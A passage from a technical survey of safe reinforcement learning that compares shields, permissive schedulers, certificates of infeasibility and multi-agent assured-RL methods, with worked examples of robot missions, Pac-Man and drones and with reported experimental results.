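The earlier two-route example, where the inner and outer thresholds are both 7/12, shows why one list per state is not enough. Half the runs on the safer route pass through a second stage that does not meet the inner threshold.

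| State | Chance of never meeting a bad state | At least 7/12? | Chance of always staying in such states |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe for good | 1 | yes | 1 |
| bad | 0 | no | 0 |
| safer route, second stage | 1/2 | no | 0 |
| safer route, first stage | 3/4 | yes | 1/2 |
| other route | 2/3 | yes | 2/3 |

At the start, neither (3/4, 1/2) nor (2/3, 2/3) dominates the other, so the algorithm keeps both, along with the mixtures between them. A policy that takes the safer route with probability x has value 2/3 − x/6 in the last column. To keep this value at or above 7/12, the policy may take the safer route at most half the time.

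The algorithm stops when some list for the initial state meets all the outer thresholds. The policy starts with that list as its memory, as Ohlmann and colleagues describe. In each state it applies the stored action distribution, and on reaching the next state it replaces its memory with the list the algorithm chose for that state. The policy can therefore take different actions on different visits to the same state. It is sound because the algorithm builds every value from valid lower bounds, so each value is itself a valid lower bound.

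The algorithm is complete only if the thresholds leave some slack, a condition that Ohlmann and colleagues call the generalised Slater assumption. In the four-state task, "always safe" avoids *failure* forever with probability exactly 0.75. The algorithm's values for *start* match those of ordinary value iteration, which approach 0.75 but never reach it. The algorithm therefore stops after 16 rounds for a threshold of 0.74 but runs forever for a threshold of 0.75, although "always safe" meets that requirement. Inner thresholds need slack too, because an inner formula does not count as true until its value reaches the threshold.

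The loop also runs forever if no policy exists, because it stops only when it finds one. Ohlmann and colleagues write that the algorithm solves the decision problem under their assumption, but as printed it can only return "yes". Like Mason after an empty search, an engineer who stops it after an hour cannot tell whether no policy exists, one exists but has too little slack, or a few more rounds would have found one.

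In the two small experiments, a robot crosses slippery ground towards a goal, past unsafe edges and a wall that divides the terrain. It must maximise the probability of always staying in states from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding the edges until it reaches the goal.

On a 7 × 7 grid, the best policy enters the corridor to the right of the wall and tries to stay in the fifth column. On average, this policy is more likely to hit an edge than one that uses the left corridor, but it is less likely to enter a high-risk state. On the second grid, which is 9 × 10 with a hole in the wall, the best policy keeps close to the right side of the wall but follows the left side if the robot has slid too far across.

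The second experiment also produced a non-convex trade-off curve. With nested formulas, a mixture of two acceptable policies may push an inner probability below its threshold, so the program does not draw lines between the points it found. The experiments show that the method works on grids with fewer than a hundred cells. Ohlmann and colleagues give no running times, so the experiments do not show whether the method could handle an AMDP with 448 states.

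### Proving that no policy exists

For requirements without nested probabilities, an engineer can prove that no policy exists. The proof is a certificate, a list of numbers that a simple program can check without relying on the model checker that produced it.

For a single target, the certificate gives each state a number x(s) of at least 0, with x = 1 in the target. For every other state s and every action a, it must satisfy

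x(s) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

No action can then raise the average value of x, so no policy, even one with memory and random choices, can reach the target from s with probability above x(s).

Suppose the owner of the four-state system wants a success probability of at least 0.8. A valid certificate assigns 0.76 to *start* and *ready*, 1 to *success* and 0 to *failure*. At *ready*, the safe procedure gives 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.3 = 0.756 and the risky one gives 0.5, so neither exceeds 0.76. At *start*, the expected value of the next state is exactly 0.76. No policy can therefore succeed with probability above 0.76, so the owner's requirement cannot be met. The true maximum is 0.75, which makes the certificate's bound slightly high but still valid.

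When there are several requirements, the certificate also assigns a weight to each one and proves an upper limit on the weighted sum that any policy can achieve. No policy can meet requirements whose weighted sum exceeds this limit, as in the method for tracing the Pareto curve. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such weights exist whenever the corresponding linear program has no solution.

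In flag collection, suppose the owner wants a success probability of at least 0.9 and a reward of at least 3.2. If a policy's score is 11.4 times its success probability plus its reward, the direct route scores 11.4 + 2 = 13.4. Policy C's route scores just under 13.4, and every other route scores less. A policy that met both requirements would score at least 11.4 × 0.9 + 3.2 = 13.46, so no policy that ends the mission can meet both, whether deterministic or randomised. A full certificate would list one number per abstract state, and the checker would test one inequality for each of the 832 combinations of option and flags.

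*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) develops such certificates for reaching or staying in sets of states and for long-run average rewards. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Baier, Chau and colleagues extend them to a broad class of properties of infinite runs, such as "the robot returns to the charger infinitely often". Their motivation is that model checkers have contained bugs.

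Checking such properties takes several steps, and each needs its own certificate. The model checker combines the MDP with automata that track the properties. It then finds the end components, sets of states in which the process can stay forever, and determines which properties hold there. This reduces the problem to one of reaching these components with given probabilities. Baier and colleagues implemented the method on top of the model checker Storm. Their tool can also search for the smallest part of an MDP that proves the result, which could help an engineer find the part of an AMDP that makes the requirements impossible to meet.

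An exact calculation of this kind would have helped with Mason's four failed runs. If a random change had given the doorway between HallA and RoomD a capture probability above 0.25, for example, no policy could have satisfied C1 unless another doorway provided a route to the goal. PRISM can detect this by computing the highest success probability over all policies. If the linear program for both constraints has a solution, that solution gives a policy directly, but an owner who insists on a deterministic policy would still have to search for one.

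A proof that no policy for an AMDP meets the constraints applies to the concrete MDP only if the AMDP is at least as favourable as the real environment. The York model meets this condition if its map is complete and no part of a doorway is safer than the hidden part. In that case, a proof that 0.9 and 3.2 cannot be achieved together also holds for the simulated robot. A proof for the AMDP with direct-view probabilities would not apply to the robot, because the robot can do better than is possible in that model.

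## Shields that check each step

Assured reinforcement learning commits the agent to one abstract policy before training starts. If the random search missed a better policy, the agent cannot find it later, because the software blocks actions that depart from the chosen policy. A shield instead permits every action from which the agent can still meet the requirement, and the agent looks for the most rewarding policy within those limits.

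A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, as the York blocking rule does. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is too risky. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) warn that replacement can interfere with learning unless the software credits each reward to the action the agent actually took.

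### Permissive schedulers

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early method of this kind. The method assumes that the engineer knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, such as the fuel a robot burns on each surface, so the agent has to learn the costs by exploring. The probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed a limit λ. A permissive scheduler lists one or more permitted actions for each state, and it is safe if every policy that uses only those actions meets the limit.

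Merging safe policies can produce an unsafe list of permitted actions. In one example, two states offer two actions each, and the limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.3. Three of the four deterministic policies are safe, and together they use all four actions. A list with all four actions also permits the fourth policy, which reaches the bad state with probability 0.36.

A complete record of such conflicts can be very large. Suppose a chain of 20 states leads to a bad state, and each state offers two actions, one that moves on with certainty and one that moves on with probability 0.5. If the probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.5¹¹, choosing any ten of the certain moves breaks the limit, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten out of 20.

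Junges and colleagues therefore compute one safe list at a time. A solver decides which actions to permit and assigns each state s a number p(s), with p = 1 in the bad states and p ≤ λ in the initial state. For every permitted action a in s, the numbers must satisfy

p(s) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · p(s′).

A certificate uses this same inequality to prove an upper bound, but here the solver also chooses which actions it applies to. The agent then uses Q-learning to find the policy on the list with the lowest cost. If that cost is still too high, the solver excludes the policies already considered and computes another list. The method is sound and complete for memoryless policies, although in the worst case it has to examine all the safe ones.

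In a 455-state model of a machine that has to follow a line, the first list contained a policy with a cost of 717.1, close to the optimum of 716.0. In an 823-state model of an exploring robot, the best cost was 113.3 after one list and 57.3 after three, compared with an optimum of 54.5. Highly permissive lists often confined the agent to a small part of the environment, because the solver could then permit every action in the states that the agent never reached.

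Flag collection suits this approach because the flags record where the robot has been. An engineer could permit the options of policies A, B and C together. In HallB with only flag D, the robot could choose RoomB or RoomC, and after RoomB it could go home or continue to RoomC. Each of these policies reaches the goal in the AMDP with probability at least 0.78. The agent would learn that policy C earns the most, so the owner would not have to choose among them in advance.

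### Comparing each action with the safest one

A solver that has to consider all the states together is slow on large models. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, check each state separately. For every action a, a model checker computes val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after taking a. The smallest of these values in a state is optval. The shield permits a if

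δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose a robot must make one last guarded crossing, with a capture probability of 0.05 in the hidden part of the doorway, 0.10 in partial view and 0.15 in direct view. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits crossing in the hidden part or in partial view, since 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and blocks crossing in direct view. The shield always permits at least one action, because the safest one passes the test for any δ. The engineer can change δ while the agent is running, for example to relax the shield when the agent stops making progress.

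The rule fails when one action carries no risk. In flag collection, a robot in HallB can always go home without passing a camera, so optval is 0 and any positive δ blocks every guarded doorway. The robot then brings home only flag D.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first learned how ghosts move from observations in small mazes. The safety model leaves out the dots, which reduces one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looks ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of a violation at some point in an endless run is often 1. Over 300 training games, the results were:

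| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps are too few to keep the player from being surrounded. The shield still raised the average score in every maze. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit increased the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent.

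These results show a large practical benefit, but the shield does not limit the total risk. The value val(a) assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after a, which the shield does not enforce. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

Könighofer and colleagues give a small example. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The total probability of failure may be at most 0.1. A shield that checks each step separately permits B at the first step, because the agent can choose A from then on and keep the total at 0.1. If the agent survives, the same reasoning permits B at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability

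1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

The same thing happens in flag collection with a limit of 0.25 on the probability of capture. The lowest possible risk after deciding to enter a room, including the way out, is 0.12 for RoomA, 0.10 for RoomB or RoomC, and 0.18 for RoomE. These are all below 0.25, so the shield always permits entry to every room. A well-trained agent would tend to choose the most rewarding route, through all the rooms, which succeeds with probability only 0.62. The shield would also let the robot enter and leave RoomB repeatedly until the camera caught it.

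Könighofer and colleagues nevertheless prefer a shield of this type. They object that counting past risks takes options away from the agent because of dangers it has already survived, and that permissive policies are hard to compute. This is reasonable if the limit describes how much risk the agent may take from now on. But an owner who wants at least 75 per cent of the robots back needs a limit on the whole mission. That limit has to count the risks a robot has survived, because other robots in the same situation did not survive them.

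The shield's developers tested it on a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than it did with no shield or with the zero-risk shield, which sent it on a long detour around the buildings.

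The adaptive shield by Brorholt and colleagues, described in the section on correcting the model, has the same limitation. It is memoryless, so it ignores the risk the agent took before reaching its current state.

### What a shield cannot observe

Adding up past risks solves the four-step example, but it does not work in general. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

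The proof uses a junction where chance sends the agent left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly fails, and the total probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A policy that fails on only one side is therefore safe, but one that fails on both is not. When the agent chooses the failing action on the left, the shield would need information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action would interfere with the safe policy that fails only on the left, but permitting it on both sides would allow a failure probability of 1.

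A shield must therefore assume something about the branches it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on those branches. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice, and permits a choice if the sum is within the limit. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1, which the shield permits. The second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it. At the junction, failing on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and failing on the right adds the same. The shield permits each failure because it assumes the safest behaviour on the other branch, so it permits the policy that always fails.

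The pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on the other branches. This guarantees that the limit is met, but in the team's experiments the shield permitted no more than one that allows no avoidable risk.

Between these extremes, the engineer can divide the permitted risk among the branches in advance. At the junction, a shield can let the agent fail with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, or use any other pair that adds up to 1. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it cannot permit any further policy without breaking the limit. They prove that saturated shields always exist and build approximations from the agent's behaviour. The software starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through the choices the agent has tried to make and permits each one if the worst policy under the enlarged shield still meets the limit. The result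 depends on the order, because an unimportant choice permitted early can use up risk that a valuable one needs later.

The agent can train while the software builds the shield, but the software must wait until the end of each run to update it. If it updated the shield during a run, it could start from the same shield and permit failure on the left in a run that went left, and failure on the right in a run that went right. The policy in use would then fail with certainty.

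In a power-management task with 797 states and a limit of 0.05 on the probability of failure, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.479 when it had no shield. A shield that limited the extra risk of each step left this probability unchanged. The shield built during operation reduced it to 0.047 and permitted 84 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that allowed no risk. The new shields were not always the most permissive. For a drone that moved at random under a limit of 0.2, the shield that limited the extra risk of each step happened to stay within the limit and permitted 84 per cent of choices, while the shield built from recorded behaviour, which guaranteed the limit, permitted 72 per cent.

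### Carrying a risk allowance

Another solution lets the agent decide how to divide the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a number q to each state, which is the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed. q starts at the owner's limit.

At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for every action a and an allowance q(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield permits the choice if

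Σ_a x(a) · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

Here β(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s′. The left condition keeps the average allowance from growing, and the right one prevents the agent from giving s′ an allowance below β(s′). A failed state must have an allowance of 1.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it chooses B, it fails with probability 0.1, and its next allowance q′ must satisfy

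0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q′ ≤ 0.1,

so q′ is 0 and only A remains for the rest of the run. If it chooses A, it keeps the whole 0.1. If it chooses between A and B with equal probability, the next allowance is (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.053, enough to choose B at the second step with probability 0.53. At the junction, the agent can pick any division of the risk between left and right, and learn from the rewards which division is best.

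In flag collection, suppose the limit on capture is 0.25 and the robot follows policy C's route, crossing in the hidden part each time. The allowance shrinks after each guarded doorway:

| Robot has just entered | Chance of getting this far | Remaining allowance |
|---|---|---|
| HallB, with flag D | 1 | 0.25 |
| RoomC | 0.95 | 0.211 |
| RoomE | 0.884 | 0.151 |
| RoomC again | 0.822 | 0.087 |
| HallB again | 0.781 | 0.039 |

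Visiting RoomB as well would carry a risk of 0.0975, which exceeds 0.039, but the shield still allows the robot to go there with probability 0.039 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.40 and head home otherwise. This is the mixture with a reward of 4.76 from the end of the Pareto-curve calculation.

Unlike the York rule, the shield also accounts for careless crossings. If the robot enters RoomB in direct view, its allowance drops from 0.25 to (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.85 ≈ 0.118. That is enough to leave in partial view, at a risk of 0.10, but too little to always leave in direct view. However, the engineer has to know which squares each camera covers, whereas the York method leaves the agent to learn this. The safety model can omit the flags, so it needs only the robot's 234 positions and a state for capture.

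#### Safety and optimality

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP meets the owner's limit, however badly trained it is. They mainly use induction on the number of steps. The probability of failing within zero steps is at most the current allowance q, because an agent that has already failed has an allowance of 1. If the probability of failing within n steps is at most the allowance in every state, then the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the average allowance of the next states, which the shield keeps at or below q.

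This proof requires the calculated values of β to be upper bounds on the true minimum risks. Ordinary value iteration approaches these risks from below, so the method uses interval iteration, which computes both lower and upper bounds. The upper bounds must also leave at least one permitted choice in every state, so that the agent never gets stuck.

If the values of β are exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP achieves as much reward as the best of all safe policies, including those that use memory and random choices. If the values are approximate, the reward converges to this optimum as the approximation improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The theorem does not guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the best policy.

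The team tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural networks to choose actions. The tasks ranged from a grid with 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with about 100,000 states. The limits on failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It learned somewhat more slowly than an agent without a shield, and much more slowly in a task where the direct path to the goal led through lava.

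The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that this type of algorithm raises the penalty while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Engineers therefore don't have to find the right penalty by hand, but the agent can break the limit while the algorithm searches for it. PPO-Lagrangian and a second algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, learned to respect the limits in these tests but earned considerably less than the shielded agent.

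### Nested requirements

A requirement that nests one probability inside another needs more than one allowance. The 2026 method *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, extends the idea to Continuing PCTL, the logic for nested safety requirements described in the previous section.

The enlarged state contains a flag for each state subformula, which shows whether the agent must satisfy it from that state. It also contains a number for each path subformula, which is the minimum probability with which the agent must satisfy it. The risk allowance, by contrast, is a maximum probability of failing. The flag for an inner formula such as P≥0.6 [ψ] is on exactly when the number for ψ is at least 0.6.

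At each step, the agent picks a probability distribution over the actions and a new set of numbers for each possible next state. The current numbers may not exceed the values given by the update rule for Continuing PCTL. Unless the flags already settle a path formula, the formula's value is the average of its numbers in the next states.

The new numbers must also be achievable. Before training, value iteration computes a set of achievable combinations for each state, and the agent may choose only from these.

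The two-route example from the previous section, where the inner and outer thresholds are both 7/12, shows how such a step works. The safer route has a 3/4 chance of never reaching a bad state but only a 1/2 chance of always satisfying the inner formula. For the other route, both chances are 2/3.

Suppose the agent proposes taking the safer route with probability 0.8. Its average chance of always satisfying the inner formula is then 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.533. This is below the required 7/12 ≈ 0.583, so the shield rejects the distribution. The software mixes it with a distribution known to be permitted, such as "always take the other route". A weight of 0.625 on the agent's proposal lowers the probability of the safer route to 0.5 and raises the average to exactly 7/12. The shield thus removes some distributions without forbidding either route.

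If the random transition then leads to the safer route, the enlarged state records 3/4 and 1/2 as the probabilities to maintain. From there, half the runs are safe for good and half reach the second stage, where the inner formula fails, which the shield has already taken into account. The agent could also have recorded 7/12 instead of 3/4, because 7/12 is enough to satisfy the inner formula. The second stage would then have to avoid bad states with probability only 1/6 instead of 1/2, so the agent could take a riskier action with a higher reward there if one were available.

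Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules satisfies the whole formula. A separate theorem extends this result to random mixtures of such policies, which matters during training because the neural network samples its choices. A mixture still satisfies the nested formula because both policies have to maintain the same numbers from the same enlarged state.

The best policy that follows the rules also earns the highest discounted reward of all policies that satisfy the formula, provided that the sets of achievable combinations are complete. If value iteration stops early and finds only some of the combinations, the agent remains safe but may miss better policies. Both theorems assume that the engineer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety.

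The experiments used the requirement

P≥q [G P≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe]]

with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The inner formula is false in states from which the agent has less than a 0.6 chance of staying safe forever, where an owner might want a person to take over. With q = 0.9, the agent must avoid all such states in at least 90 per cent of runs. This is stricter than avoiding unsafe states with probability 0.9, because it also rules out states that are merely dangerous.

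The four tasks were a data buffer for media streaming, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and two versions of Pac-Man, the larger of which has more than 100,000 states even when the coins are not counted. PPO learned under both requirements in all four tasks. The experiments show that the method can run on models far larger than the York AMDP. The team tested no other requirement or method, so the experiments don't measure how much reward the agent loses under the nested requirement compared with a simpler one.

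### Learning from an abstraction of the costs

The methods above build the safety model first and then let the agent learn under a fixed set of rules. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) combines an abstract model with learning differently, using a constrained MDP. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. Simão and colleagues note that most agents for constrained MDPs guarantee safety only after learning.

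A limit on expected total cost can also limit a probability. If capture has a cost of 1 and ends the mission, the undiscounted expected total cost equals the probability of capture. With a discount factor of 0.99, a capture at step 100 would count as 0.37, so the same limit on discounted cost would allow many more captures.

In AlwaysSafe, an expert supplies an abstract model that keeps only the variables relevant to the costs. Simão and colleagues require every policy for this model to have the same expected cost in it as in the full environment. In flag collection, an abstraction for limiting capture could leave out the flags. It would still contain the robot's single steps, whereas the York AMDP combines them into options.

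A policy computed on the abstract model is safe, but it may earn little reward because it ignores the variables left out of the model. A robot that ignores its flags cannot decide to go home once it has collected enough. A policy for the full environment can use the flags, but it is not guaranteed to be safe while the agent is still learning how the environment works. The algorithm therefore starts with a conservative policy and later switches to a more rewarding one without exceeding the cost limit. Simão and colleagues prove that this is safe under their assumptions. In their experiments, the agent stayed within the limit even when safe behaviour reduced the reward. Where safety and reward were aligned, the abstraction also improved the agent's performance.

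### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in how much the engineer has to know before training:

| Method | Required knowledge | Total limit holds during training | If nothing is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured reinforcement learning | map and expected risks of a trained agent | no | search returns no policy |
| Permissive schedulers | all transition probabilities, but not costs | yes | solver finds no list |
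| Shield relative to safest action | model of the safety-relevant part | no | safest action remains |
| Risk allowance | exact probabilities of the safety-relevant part | yes | shield cannot start |
| SC2 | exact probabilities of the safety-relevant part | yes | value iteration may never end |
| AlwaysSafe | abstraction that preserves expected costs | yes, for the expected cost | no safe abstract policy to start from |

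Where the table lists exact probabilities as a requirement, errors in those probabilities invalidate the guarantee, as they do in ARL. The robust shield described earlier relaxes this requirement.

ARL still has the advantage that it can check C2, a minimum expected reward, and plan a route to the goal. A shield that limits only the risk of capture could again let the robot wait forever. Könighofer and colleagues suggest blocking any action that would make the goal unreachable, such as draining the battery too early, and relying on the agent's random exploration to reach the goal eventually. This does not guarantee that any minimum share of missions will succeed within a useful time.

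When no action is safe enough, a formal shield does not exist, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the requirement if possible. If the agent has already entered such a state, they suggest a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. Brorholt and colleagues loosen the last option slightly, permitting the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe. A fallback keeps the agent running, but the original limit no longer applies from that state onwards.

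With the risk-allowance method, the engineer can calculate before training how far to relax the requirement. In the four-state task, the safest policy fails with probability 0.25, the minimum calculated at *start*, so no shield can enforce an owner's limit of 0.2. With a limit of exactly 0.25, the agent has to use the safe procedure at every attempt, but with a limit of 0.3 it may sometimes use the risky one.

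## Use with several agents, neural networks and language-model agents

When several robots share a task, the owner's limits apply to the team, so a risk that one robot takes leaves less for the others. Riley and colleagues extended ARL to this case with two robots that patrol six rooms of a simulated nuclear power plant. The robots must visit every room three times. One room is radioactive, and each visit to it carries a risk of damage between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the hallways the robot uses. The team has three constraints:

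- P≥0.80 [F finished]: the robots complete the patrol with probability at least 0.8.
- R≥0.35 [F finished]: the batteries do not drop below 35 per cent.
- R≤0.20 [F finished]: the total risk of damage is at most 0.2.

### The joint abstract model

The AMDP records which room each robot is in and how many times the team has visited each room, counting up to three. This gives 6² × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations. Each abstract action moves one robot to another room and uses as much battery as the longest likely route would.

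In the printed code, every move always succeeds, and radiation appears only as a risk value that PRISM adds up. A deterministic policy therefore finishes the patrol with probability 0 or 1, so any threshold above 0 has the same effect as 0.8. Adding up the risks is cautious, because the sum is never lower than the probability of at least one accident. Three visits by the safest route add up to 0.09, while the probability of damage is 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.087. Three visits by the most exposed route add up to 0.21, which exceeds the limit.

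In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) automates part of the modelling. The engineer fills in a table of possible moves with their rewards and costs, and a program writes the PRISM file. PRISM's multi-objective solver then computes the trade-off between battery use and risk, so this version needs no random search. But the joint model grows quickly. It has up to 4.2 million combinations of positions and visits with eight patrol points and two robots, and up to 5.6 billion with eleven points and three robots.

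The resulting policy is a list of moves, each assigned to one robot. During training, the software removes from each robot's options the moves that the list does not assign to it. In the first experiment, each robot had two rooms of its own and shared two others. Another team had two light robots and a heavy one with better shielding. Riley entered separate figures for battery use and risk for each type, and the solver assigned the long trips to the light robots and nearly all the radioactive points to the heavy one.

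### Risk and learning time in the patrols

In the first experiment, the unrestricted robots needed more than 150 of the 200 training episodes to learn to complete the patrol consistently. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but used too much battery. The restricted robots learned faster and stayed within the risk limit throughout training.

Riley's thesis reports larger tests, each repeated five times:

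| Task | Robots | Risk limit | Risk under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol of 8 points | 2 | 0.10 | about 0.07 |
| Patrol of 6 points | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.15 at the end |
| Patrol of 11 points | 3 | 0.20 | mostly 0.08 to 0.15 |
| Flag collection in 9 rooms with cameras | 3 | 0.30 | below 0.30 |

On the eight-point patrol, the unrestricted robots repeatedly exceeded the limit, even late in training. The restricted robots had less battery left than the unrestricted ones for the first 200 of 300 episodes, then improved sharply.

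Riley calculates these figures by adding up the probabilities assigned to the risks the robots took, rather than by counting damaged robots. The results therefore show that the robots avoided the forbidden moves, but they would not reveal a wrong estimate of the radiation risk.

Riley compared three learning algorithms on the six-point patrol. Independent Q-learning ignores the other robot's actions, Team-Q learns values for joint actions, and WoLF-PHC directly adjusts the probability of each action.

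| Algorithm | Battery left | Final risk | Last episode with an empty battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 0.15 | 130 |
| Team-Q | 51% | 0.10 | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 0.11 | 100 |

If all three robots trained under the same abstract policy, the different risks mean that the restrictions left them some choice in how often or by which route they entered the radioactive room.

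The camera task used neural networks instead of Q-tables. The abstract policy predicted seven flags, one more than the owner required. At first, the robots got in each other's way near the start, but eventually they reliably collected all seven.

Riley also tested reusing old Q-values after the environment changed. Two robots searched a damaged building for flags, and then new openings between rooms made all six flags reachable at the same risk. Robots that relearned from scratch first found all six after about 450 episodes and did so reliably after 1,000. With Q-values copied for three unchanged rooms, these figures fell to 150 and 350. This reduction is much larger than the roughly 10 per cent in Mason's tests, but Riley calls the setup ideal because the copied values left only about half of the states to learn.

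### Planning for careless robots

The original method assumes that a trained robot crosses each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), at Imperial College London, addressed this weakness in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*. They placed three robots in the York flag-collection building. The concrete model is a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents act at once, and has 234³ × 64 ≈ 820 million states.

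They use two abstract models that differ only in their probabilities. In one, the robots always cross in direct view of the camera, and in the other they always cross in the hidden part. A policy must meet the limits on capture in the direct-view model, so that these limits account for robots that have not yet learned where to cross. It must meet the requirements on reaching the goal and collecting rewards in the hidden-view model.

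El Mqirmi and colleagues also give an algorithm for building the abstraction. It first groups states with the same labels, then splits any group in which one state allows a move that another cannot match, even over several steps. Once no more splits are needed, the abstract and concrete games satisfy the same PCTL formulas, apart from those with next-step operators or time limits. The equivalence proof does not strictly cover the two models in the experiment, because the real game offers all three views at each doorway and a model with only one of them is not equivalent to it. The two models are better understood as a worst and a best case for each crossing.

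The team generated 1,000 joint policies, and the model checker Storm found one that met every constraint. If one policy in 1,000 is acceptable, another random search of the same size would have a 37% chance of finding none.

During training, the software blocked any action that the chosen policy did not allow and gave the robot a penalty of 1. It also gave a reward of 1 for each completed option, which discourages waiting. The results were:

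| | Captured: limit | Direct-view model | Learned | Reaches goal: minimum | Hidden-view model | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Robot 2 | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.80 | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| Robot 3 | 0.30 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.839 | 0.838 |

The learned policies met all the constraints. Robot 3 did worse than the hidden-view model predicted, because in about 7 per cent of missions it neither reached the goal nor was caught. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that teammates were caught too rarely in training for the remaining robots to learn how to continue.

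In a comparison experiment, the robots trained without blocking, and an episode ended with a penalty whenever a robot departed from the abstract policy. The final policies were nearly as good as those trained with blocking, and all three robots reached the goal with probability 0.829. But the robots departed from the abstract policy in 61 per cent of training episodes, so the main benefit of blocking here was safety during training.

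### Checking a trained neural policy

After training, an engineer who knows the environment's probabilities can check the learned policy itself, without assuming that the agent learned what the abstract model predicts. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this by building the Markov chain that a neural network induces in an MDP:

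1. Start in the initial state and compute the network's probability for each action.
2. Add every state that an action with a probability above zero can reach.
3. Compute the transition probabilities between states, as for any randomised policy.
4. Repeat this for every new state, then check the PCTL formula in Storm.

The method only needs the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design.

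Gross and Spieker tested it on three small games. The table compares each trained policy with the highest probability that any policy can produce:

| Game and event | States | Transitions | Trained policy | Highest possible | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the player crosses the road | 496 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 1 | 11 |
| Crazy Climber: a collision occurs | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1 | 1 | 1,313 |
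| Avoidance: a collision occurs in under 100 steps | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1 | 1,325 |

Storm takes only 0.4 seconds for the 40,960 states of Crazy Climber without a network, so nearly all the time with a network goes into evaluating it and building the chain.

An older shortcut is to consider only the network's most likely action in each state. In Crazy Climber, this reduces the model to 8,192 states but gives a collision probability of 0, although the true probability is 1. Actions that the network rarely chooses can still make a collision certain over a long run.

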